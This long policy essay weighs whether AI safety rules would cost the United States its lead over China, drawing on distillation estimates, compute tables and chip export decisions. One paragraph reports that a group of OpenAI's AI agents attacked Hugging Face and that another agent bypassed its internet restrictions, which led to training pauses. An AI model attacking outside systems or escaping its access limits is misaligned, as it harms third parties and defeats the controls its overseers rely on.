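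Most bills fail, and most of those that pass have nothing to do with frontier models. States enacted 131 of the 2025 bills, about 12%. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, 17 restricted or required labels on AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. Only Colorado put broad duties on developers, in a discrimination law that it was already considering revising. They concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting rules for a national industry "has not materialized".

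Since then the laws on frontier models have become more alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as one template and "a de facto national compliance standard". The laws differ in their deadlines, agencies, audits and whistleblower protections, and a company has to file separately in each state. But a developer that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. All three states also let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard if state officials recognise one, although Illinois requires it to include audits.

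Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws also apply to developers outside the three states if people in those states can use their models. In principle that includes Chinese companies, which weakens OpenAI's complaint that state laws burden only American firms. The complaint still has some force, because a state would have a hard time collecting a fine from a company in Beijing.

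The case for a single standard is stronger for businesses that use AI than for those that train frontier models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued for one at a Washington event. He said some states require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do it. He also warned that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult, and that smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs. These conflicts are real, but age checks don't affect how fast OpenAI or Anthropic can train a model.

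A single state could still cause trouble for all developers. New York's 2025 bill would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, and few developers could give up doing business in New York. But Congress can override a state law quickly. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall that President Obama signed a law overriding Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food less than a month after the Vermont law took effect.

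### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in the debate comes from CCIA, whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 to 2035. Only $39 billion of this is lower procurement costs, from contractors becoming more productive. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, because he expects businesses to adopt AI sooner and the economy to grow faster as a result.

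This estimate depends almost entirely on how much faster the economy would grow. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for each dollar the economy produces, so $561 billion in extra tax implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over ten years, all of it from removing state laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that the savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener estimated no more than $269 billion for the same policy, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from tax. CCIA's tax figure is almost three times Wagener's, which is a good reason not to base policy on either estimate.

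Wagener also has an interest in the answer, since CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Even if the estimate were sound, it would have little bearing on frontier safety laws, because it covers every kind of state AI law and concerns how quickly American businesses adopt AI. Repealing the three state laws on catastrophic risk would leave in place most of the regulation that supposedly holds back the $3.3 trillion.

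### Waiting for permission

Under the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned about, delays would depend more on the regulator's speed than on anything the developer did. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the FDA employs thousands of scientists and built up its powers over most of a century, while an AI regulator would start with a small staff and a growing workload. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An office that could clear 30 models promptly would need several times the staff to clear 200 as quickly, unless Congress raised the threshold or exempted all but the largest developers.

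Trump's executive order 14409 of June 2026 avoids imposing a delay by making the review voluntary. It directs federal agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to qualify, and invites their developers to give the government access before release. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the White House nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over fears that it would be a "blocker" to innovation. The 30-day window in the final version can't delay a company that declines to take part. But developers may not be able to tell in advance whether their models qualify, and the firm warns that voluntary standards may later become binding.

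Anthropic's plan to let the government block models that fail independent tests, which Axios reported in July, falls between these two. Under an FDA for AI, a safe model waits as long as a dangerous one, whereas under Anthropic's plan, a model that passes would be delayed only by the tests, and the government would mainly hold up models it had a reason to stop. The length of the testing delay depends on when testers get access. If they can start on a nearly finished model, much of their work would overlap with the checks the company runs anyway.

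The FRONTIER Act requires no routine testing, but its emergency power lets the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one. Back-to-back orders could keep the model out of use for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. An order could also stop the company from developing the model or using it internally, which ordinary release rules do not restrict. A suspension that long would be a serious loss for the company, but the secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and rivals could keep working. The United States would therefore lose that time only if the suspended developer was well ahead of other American companies.

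### Models held back in 2026

The government stopped a frontier model in June 2026 without any such law. Officials worried that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Slaughter and May, the government used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. More than 100 approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. On 30 June the government lifted all the restrictions except those on Mythos for organisations outside the United States.

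Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. The actual loss was smaller, because the directive stopped customers from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from building the next one. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, led the best Chinese model by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index. The suspension must have hurt Anthropic's sales and its customers' trust, but there is no sign that it reduced the American lead in capability.

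The episode also counts against the claim that blocking safety laws would keep the government out of developers' way. The administration most hostile to regulation used a power meant for exports to take a leading American model offline, and its order was so hard to carry out that it affected Americans as well. A law that set out tests, deadlines and a right of appeal might have caused less disruption.

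The companies also paused work voluntarily, and some of these pauses affected development more than the June directive did. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after a group of its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions, and said it would resume only when it had more safeguards in place.

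No safety statute ordered these pauses. They show that stopping to fix a safety problem can take weeks or longer, so a rule that forced developers to stop after every serious incident could noticeably shorten the American lead. But developers may have to stop even without a rule. A law requiring precautions that a careful company would take anyway would delay that company little, and a test that catches a fault early may prevent a longer pause later. Only the time a rule adds beyond what a company would already spend on safety should count against the rule.

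### Chips, power and public trust

Hardware costs slow developers much more than any of the state laws do. In The Future Society's 2023 estimate for a model trained with 10^26 operations, chips and other equipment made up €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion total, or 97%. A 1% rise in the price of the main chips would have added almost €14 million, about ten times the estimated cost of complying with the strict European draft. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of final training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Compliance costs would have to grow just as fast to keep their already tiny share of the total.

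AI chips need buildings and electricity, and communities can refuse to provide them. Sacks has objected to bans on new data centres. Yet the federal law that Trump asked his advisers in December 2025 to draft would leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure in place. At Schruers's event Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, said that voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance and data centres. If he is right, unpopular AI companies will find it harder to get sites to build on.

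Some conservatives think public distrust is the real threat to American leadership. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2025) notes that 83% of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. She argues that China can make people adopt AI while America has to persuade them, so "scale without trust fails to scale at all". She cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. Dorsey accepts that Congress may need to override conflicting state laws, but wants it to pass federal standards first.

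Her evidence only weakly supports her conclusion. People often tell pollsters that a law would change their behaviour and then act as before, and the finding that 83% of Chinese people like AI suggests that Beijing hardly needs to compel them to use it. Most of the harms she lists involve chatbots and children, so better frontier safety laws might do little for trust. Adoption matters when companies compete for customers, but a company could reach superintelligence first even if the public were sceptical. Still, her argument weakens the claim that less regulation always helps America compete, because a technology that people refuse to use brings little economic power.

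Schruers gave the best reply from industry at the December 2026 event. He said the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and he didn't defend having no rules. On audits, he argued that lawmakers must first decide what an auditor should measure and against which standard, and suggested building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is a fair objection to the audit laws, since an audit without an agreed standard could meet the legal requirement without reassuring anyone. But it is an argument for writing the standards before Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

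## If American developers slowed down, would China overtake them?

A rule that slowed American developers would give China the lead only if Chinese developers kept up their current pace. The common view is that they would, because the two countries progress independently, so each month of American delay would shorten America's lead by a month. If American companies stopped for six months, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to two weeks, and a stop of more than six and a half months would put China ahead.

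Beijing is unlikely to slow down by choice. When Dario Amodei called on American companies to limit the pace of frontier AI development in September 2026, China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But Chinese developers might slow down anyway if American ones did. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who sometimes goes faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

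ChinaTalk tested the drafting view in late 2026 by combining two lines of work. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought had described how the United States might pace AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had estimated how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that this strengthens the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China.

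### What a follower gains

Much of the cost of developing a frontier model comes from finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. A competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can skip many of those that failed.

Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough to let others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. In ChinaTalk's example, a company that waits a few months also buys training data and practice environments for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings elsewhere.

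Distillation lets a follower avoid much of the computing that reinforcement learning requires. American developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, and Hindustan Times reports that they now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese company can instead train on the outputs of American models, and CNAS (2026) notes that it can target the skills it wants by choosing which questions to ask them.

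In one DeepSeek experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The result shows how well this method works on small models, but not how much American models contributed to China's best ones.

Chinese companies use distillation on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the three firms in Anthropic's February disclosure had used more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also reported that distillation cannot reproduce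 a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

ChinaTalk starts with the measured gap of six to seven months, which rests mainly on Epoch AI's comparisons. To estimate the gap without drafting, it relies on IFP's analysis of compute. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth slightly more than distillation alone, so it puts the gap without drafting at 13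 to 14 months.

A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so by IFP's figures each doubling adds 3.25 months to the lead. Distillation's 6.5 months are therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the 16-fold compute advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used 2025 spending figures to estimate that America had five times China's compute, and forecast a lead of only three to six months. At IFP's rate, a fivefold advantage is worth about seven and a half months, which would leave hardly anything for distillation to explain. Drafting would also account for less of the 13 months if, as ChinaTalk believes, the true lead is about two months longer than the public one.

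Other analysts reach similar conclusions in less detail. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft and others put the gap at three to six months, and Khan estimates that it could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a hawkish source, also attributes China's position largely to distillation, citing how steadily its models have trailed by a few months. But the lag would also be steady if both countries' compute grew at the same rate, so it is weak evidence of copying.

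The best-informed doubts about how much distillation helps Chinese companies come from people who train models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that examples copied from another model mostly provide a starting point, and that "the real capabilities leaps" come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and thinks Chinese experts could write the examples themselves if they had to. Companies copy them because it is much cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says a company can catch up much faster in a particular area by distilling a model that is strongest there, but calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February very mixed.

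If Beren is right, 6.5 months is too high. But reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, which Chinese developers lack, so having to do more of it themselves would still slow them down.

Even on ChinaTalk's figures, drafting cannot protect a leader that stops for good. Suppose American developers halted while China's compute kept growing as before. If Chinese developers kept every benefit of drafting, they would catch up in about six and a half months. If they lost all those benefits at once, they would still have their own chips and researchers, and would catch up in about 13 months. The drafting view therefore suggests that America could slow down for some months without losing its lead, but it is a poor argument for an indefinite halt.

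### Limiting what developers can use

ChinaTalk's first scenario limits either compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects that America would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Giving up compute would shrink the American lead less than it seems, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last one. If American developers gave up half their compute, perhaps by assigning it to safety work, their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight. They would lose one of four doublings, and so a quarter of the 13-month lead that compute gives them, or three and a quarter months. The table applies the same rate to other cuts.

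| American compute given up | Advantage left | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation still recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

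If distillation keeps its full value, giving up half the compute halves the actual lead, and giving up three quarters erases it. That is a bigger loss than ChinaTalk's summary suggests. But distillation would probably lose value as the gap closed, because Chinese companies would have less left to copy. The last column is therefore probably more accurate over a year or two, and the column before it over the first few months, while Chinese companies still have plenty of collected material to use.

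These figures are for a single cut, after which both countries' compute grows at the same rate. A fixed cap would be much riskier. If American compute stopped growing, the lead from compute would shrink by another three and a quarter months every time China's compute doubled, so the risk depends on how fast China can add chips.

The arithmetic does not cover the limit on automated research, because IFP's conversion comes from a period when people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems now make that research several times faster, a developer might lose far more by giving them up than by giving up chips, and a Chinese rival that kept using them would gain on it every month. ChinaTalk treats both limits as one scenario, but it makes a considerably stronger case for limiting compute than for limiting automated research.

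### Holding finished models back

In the second scenario, developers keep building but wait longer before releasing each model so they can test its safety. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap with China would probably hold and might even widen.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and keeps it in-house for two months, the extra time ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. It releases the model on 1 March, and a Chinese company matches it in mid-September, six and a half months later. Now suppose a rule adds six months of testing and moves the release to 1 September.

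If the Chinese company needed nothing from the American model, it would still match that model in mid-September, and America's public lead would fall to two weeks. If it depended on the model's outputs, it could not start collecting them until September. A full six-month delay would push its own model to the following March and restore the public lead to six and a half months. A three-month delay would make the public lead three and a half months.

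Counted from 1 January, the lead inside the companies would be eight and a half months in the first case and 14 and a half in the second. It would not shrink in either case as long as the American company kept working on the next model, so the second case puts at risk only the lead that customers see. Losing a full six months of that lead is close to the worst that could happen, because IFP thinks distillation is worth only about 6.5 months in total.

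Theft could change this calculation. ChinaTalk counts it as a form of drafting, but delaying release doesn't prevent it, and a company that holds models longer has more unreleased ones to steal. A Chinese rival that stole the weights during the delay could run the model immediately, without training its own, and would have it before American customers did. Stolen methods would matter too, since most of the research budget is spent discovering them. A rule that lengthened testing would also need to require better security.

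If Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-month hold would also leave network defenders only two weeks to make repairs before a downloadable model caught up. The government could avoid this by letting defenders use a model during testing, as it did in June 2026 when it restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations first.

### Could Chinese developers manage without American models?

The most serious objection to the drafting view is that Chinese companies copy because it is convenient, and would innovate if they had to. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has acted on a similar belief. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thought distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap with the leader and would make it hard to truly surpass it, while The Information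 reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. In 2024, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng similarly warned that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

ChinaTalk is sceptical, though it discusses only efficiency. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to discover better methods faster, because companies with more compute can run more experiments. Chinese advances also spread to American companies. DeepSeek has found important ways to make models cheaper, but AI Under Heaven observes that most Chinese innovations still go into products that imitate American ones. Its source on a trip to China thought that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

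This reply is convincing for a delay of six months but much less so for one of several years. China has the talent, since more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and a long American slowdown would give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own methods. Some already need American models less than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies distil because they lack data, while the large technology groups can draw on data from their other businesses. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught the large groups distilling, but in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing so.

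American companies began to partly test the objection in autumn 2026, when they tightened their defences against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to collect it. Anthropic also charges for requests its model refuses. It says early evidence suggests it has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

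Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the code by running it.

The defences seem to have had some effect. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of them, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, Z.ai will have responded to the pressure with the kind of innovation the objection predicts.

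If American companies stopped Chinese firms from copying their models through distillation, the American lead might grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American releases, so a later American slowdown would do less to hold it back, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict both distillation and Chinese access to compute so that democracies have a "commanding lead" by 2028. These restrictions would also weaken Anthropic's competitors.

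### Revenue and market share

A slowdown would hurt American companies' sales, which could leave them with less money for chips and research. ChinaTalk agrees that they would lose revenue but argues that it would not necessarily go to Chinese rivals. Some customers would keep using the older American model, especially if a rule bound every American developer and no domestic competitor had anything newer.

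The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so if a tenth of the two American companies' revenue moved to them, their income would roughly double. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the smaller ones, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, are not profitable and must keep releasing models to raise the funds they need to continue. But they may lack the computing capacity to serve many new customers, as Moonshot did in July when it had to stop taking subscriptions.

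Customers can run Chinese open-weight models on American servers, so Chinese developers can gain users without any Chinese computing capacity, though they earn little money this way. Around 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, already build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A hold on American models would make Chinese ones more appealing. Axios said Kimi K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". If American companies had been holding models for six extra months, K3 would have competed with American products from the winter, and would probably have topped every public ranking if Moonshot could still have built it by July.

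For someone who worries about market share, this is a good reason to oppose release delays. Customers do switch back when a better model appears, but a company that has adapted a Chinese model to its own data has some reason to keep it. Beijing could also end the supply of open-weight models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a major security incident could change the government's attitude to releasing them.

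### Measurements that would settle the matter

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in months is not enough to answer this question. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap. The effect of a slowdown depends on the forward-looking one, and specifically on how long Chinese developers would need without new American models to learn from.

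The crackdown on distillation offers the best chance to find out how much the practice helps China keep up. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen from six or seven months towards 13. If Beren is right, it should hardly move. Tom's Hardware forecasts nine months. But Washington also tightened its rules on overseas computing on 19 November, so either measure could explain a wider gap. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the effects apart. He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of compute to delay the large training runs behind new flagships.

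If ByteDance has kept to Zhang's ban, it could serve as a rough comparison group, because defences against distillation should hurt it much less than they hurt Moonshot or Z.ai. If all three fell behind equally, losing access to distillation would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would have to allow for ByteDance's greater resources.

A developer could measure the effect of training on another company's outputs more directly by training two large models with the same compute, only one of them on such outputs, and comparing them on private tests. Independent counts of the compute each country's developers use for research would show whether the American advantage is closer to five times or 16 times. The 18 days in June 2026 when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 could show the effect on the market, because cloud providers and resellers know whether Anthropic's customers moved to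 OpenAI, to an older Claude model or to a Chinese model.

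## Do US chip sales to China fit the argument?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered action against state AI laws in the name of winning the AI race. That same month, he agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its more powerful chips to China. Critics see a contradiction, because Chinese developers are short of compute and an administration that cared above all about the lead would keep the chips from them before it worried about safety plans. The strength of this criticism depends on how much compute China already has and how much it can produce itself.

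### Two unequal stocks

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had about half the power of the world average. The gap is widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts the US share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

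Five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the world total was 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, those five held about 12 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips they smuggled in or rented abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

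The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the distillation estimate, counts China's domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips together. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports the institute's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the 2027 figure. The 2026 total is less than the roughly 5 million that Epoch attributes to Google alone at the end of 2025.

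### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also about seven times as powerful on paper. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

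The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch expects that if Huawei had to use only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing the generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. American controls also keep the best chip-making machines out of China. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

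Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of domestic sales in 2026, up from 45% the year before. China could still be short of compute, because market share doesn't measure quantity. If American suppliers leave, Chinese companies can win almost the whole market while supplying much less compute than their customers want.

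### From the H20 to rented chips

The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export controls, and sales stopped. In July it reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial supply-chain materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. That autumn the White House blocked the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design.

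In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Progress calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and says Huawei does not plan to match it before the end of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government vetted each buyer, and every chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, remained off limits.

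*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Since an H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, these licences covered about as much compute as Huawei will make in 2026. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but many of them may not have reached a Chinese data centre. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

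The controversy of November 2026 began with a New York Times report on 29 October. It said US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing denied trying to spy on Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia then told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied the directors.

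On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, which they had been doing mostly in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, which could become a large loophole, and it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. The Commerce Department noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department of holding back tighter controls, and that Trump defended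 Lutnick, saying Lutnick did not want to worsen relations with China.

Members of both parties in Congress want to go further and put chip limits in the annual defence bill. Huang's reinstatement added momentum to the effort, Lau and colleagues write, and the leaders of both parties in the House support it. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

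### The case for selling

The administration's defence of the sales starts from David Sacks's warning that Huawei could take 80% of the world market. If the United States wins when other countries build on American technology, every chip Nvidia sells in China is a gain, because it is a sale Huawei doesn't make. Officials applied similar reasoning to the H200, reportedly concluding that selling an older design could slow China's push for independence while the newest designs preserved the American lead.

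Nvidia also warned Washington in November 2026 that cutting China off from rented Blackwell chips would backfire by making Beijing build its own faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). The newsletter Geopolitechs describes how this shift could become permanent. Customers would get used to local suppliers, programmers would write for Chinese software platforms, and by the time Washington relaxed its controls, nobody in China would need Nvidia.

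There is some evidence for this. After the November rule, Tencent considered moving up to half of its planned 2027 Nvidia budget of at least 30 billion yuan to Chinese suppliers, while Alibaba and ByteDance planned to spend more on chips they design themselves. DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's latest chips. But Reuters, which Freedom Bunker cites for the budgets, also found that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and analysts expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. The controls are both moving money to Chinese chipmakers and reducing the amount of compute Chinese companies get.

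Beijing's response to the H200 is harder for Nvidia to explain. When Washington offered the chips, China in effect blocked them to make its companies buy domestic ones. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with most of the decline coming after Washington agreed to resume sales. The Institute for Progress had predicted that Beijing would create artificial demand for Chinese chips, so American sales would do little to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia can fairly reply that the first controls, in 2022, led China to make self-sufficiency a priority, but lifting some of them three years later did not change that.

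Sacks's fear about Huawei also looks exaggerated on Epoch's figures. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could make, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei cannot supply its home market, so it is unlikely to take 80% of the world market by 2030.

### Chips and safety rules, in months

The critics mainly answer that chips matter to the lead more than almost anything else Washington controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and helped its developers close the gap with American models.

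The Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling allows a rough comparison between chip sales and safety rules. Three million H200s would have raised China's 2026 stock from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 7.6 million, which is about 0.72 of a doubling, or 2.4 months. The table applies the same method to the chips Washington licensed and to the rental rule, which ChinaTalk estimates covers a third of the compute China can use for frontier training.

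| Measure | Rough effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| China receives three million H200s | 2.4 months shorter |
| China receives the 880,000 licensed chips | 0.8 months shorter |
| The rental rule removes all the rented frontier compute | 1.9 months longer |
| California, New York and Illinois enforce their safety laws | Close to no change |
| A regulator holds each new model for 30 days | Up to 1 month shorter if all other work stops, little change if it continues |
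| A regulator holds each new model for 90 days | Up to 3 months shorter if all other work stops, little change if it continues |

These figures assume that Chinese developers would divide extra chips among themselves in the same proportions as their current ones, and that compute will affect the lead as it did in the past. ChinaTalk instead measures the delay before China's frontier compute reaches a given level. It finds that for every 10% of rented compute the rule actually stops, the delay grows by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay China's compute by more than five months, but its models would fall behind by less, because drafting makes up part of the difference.

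The critics are clearly right about existing safety laws, because selling even the licensed chips would have shrunk the US lead more than those laws do. They would be wrong about a regulator that froze a developer's whole operation for three months, but nobody with much influence in Washington has proposed one. In practice, though, the H200 decision did little damage, mostly because Beijing refused the chips.

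### Which race is the defence about?

Sacks and Huang can consistently defend chip sales to China if winning means supplying the world with American chips and models. On that view, an H200 in a Tencent data centre is a gain. Someone who holds this view can also oppose requiring approval before a model is released, because a late release loses sales.

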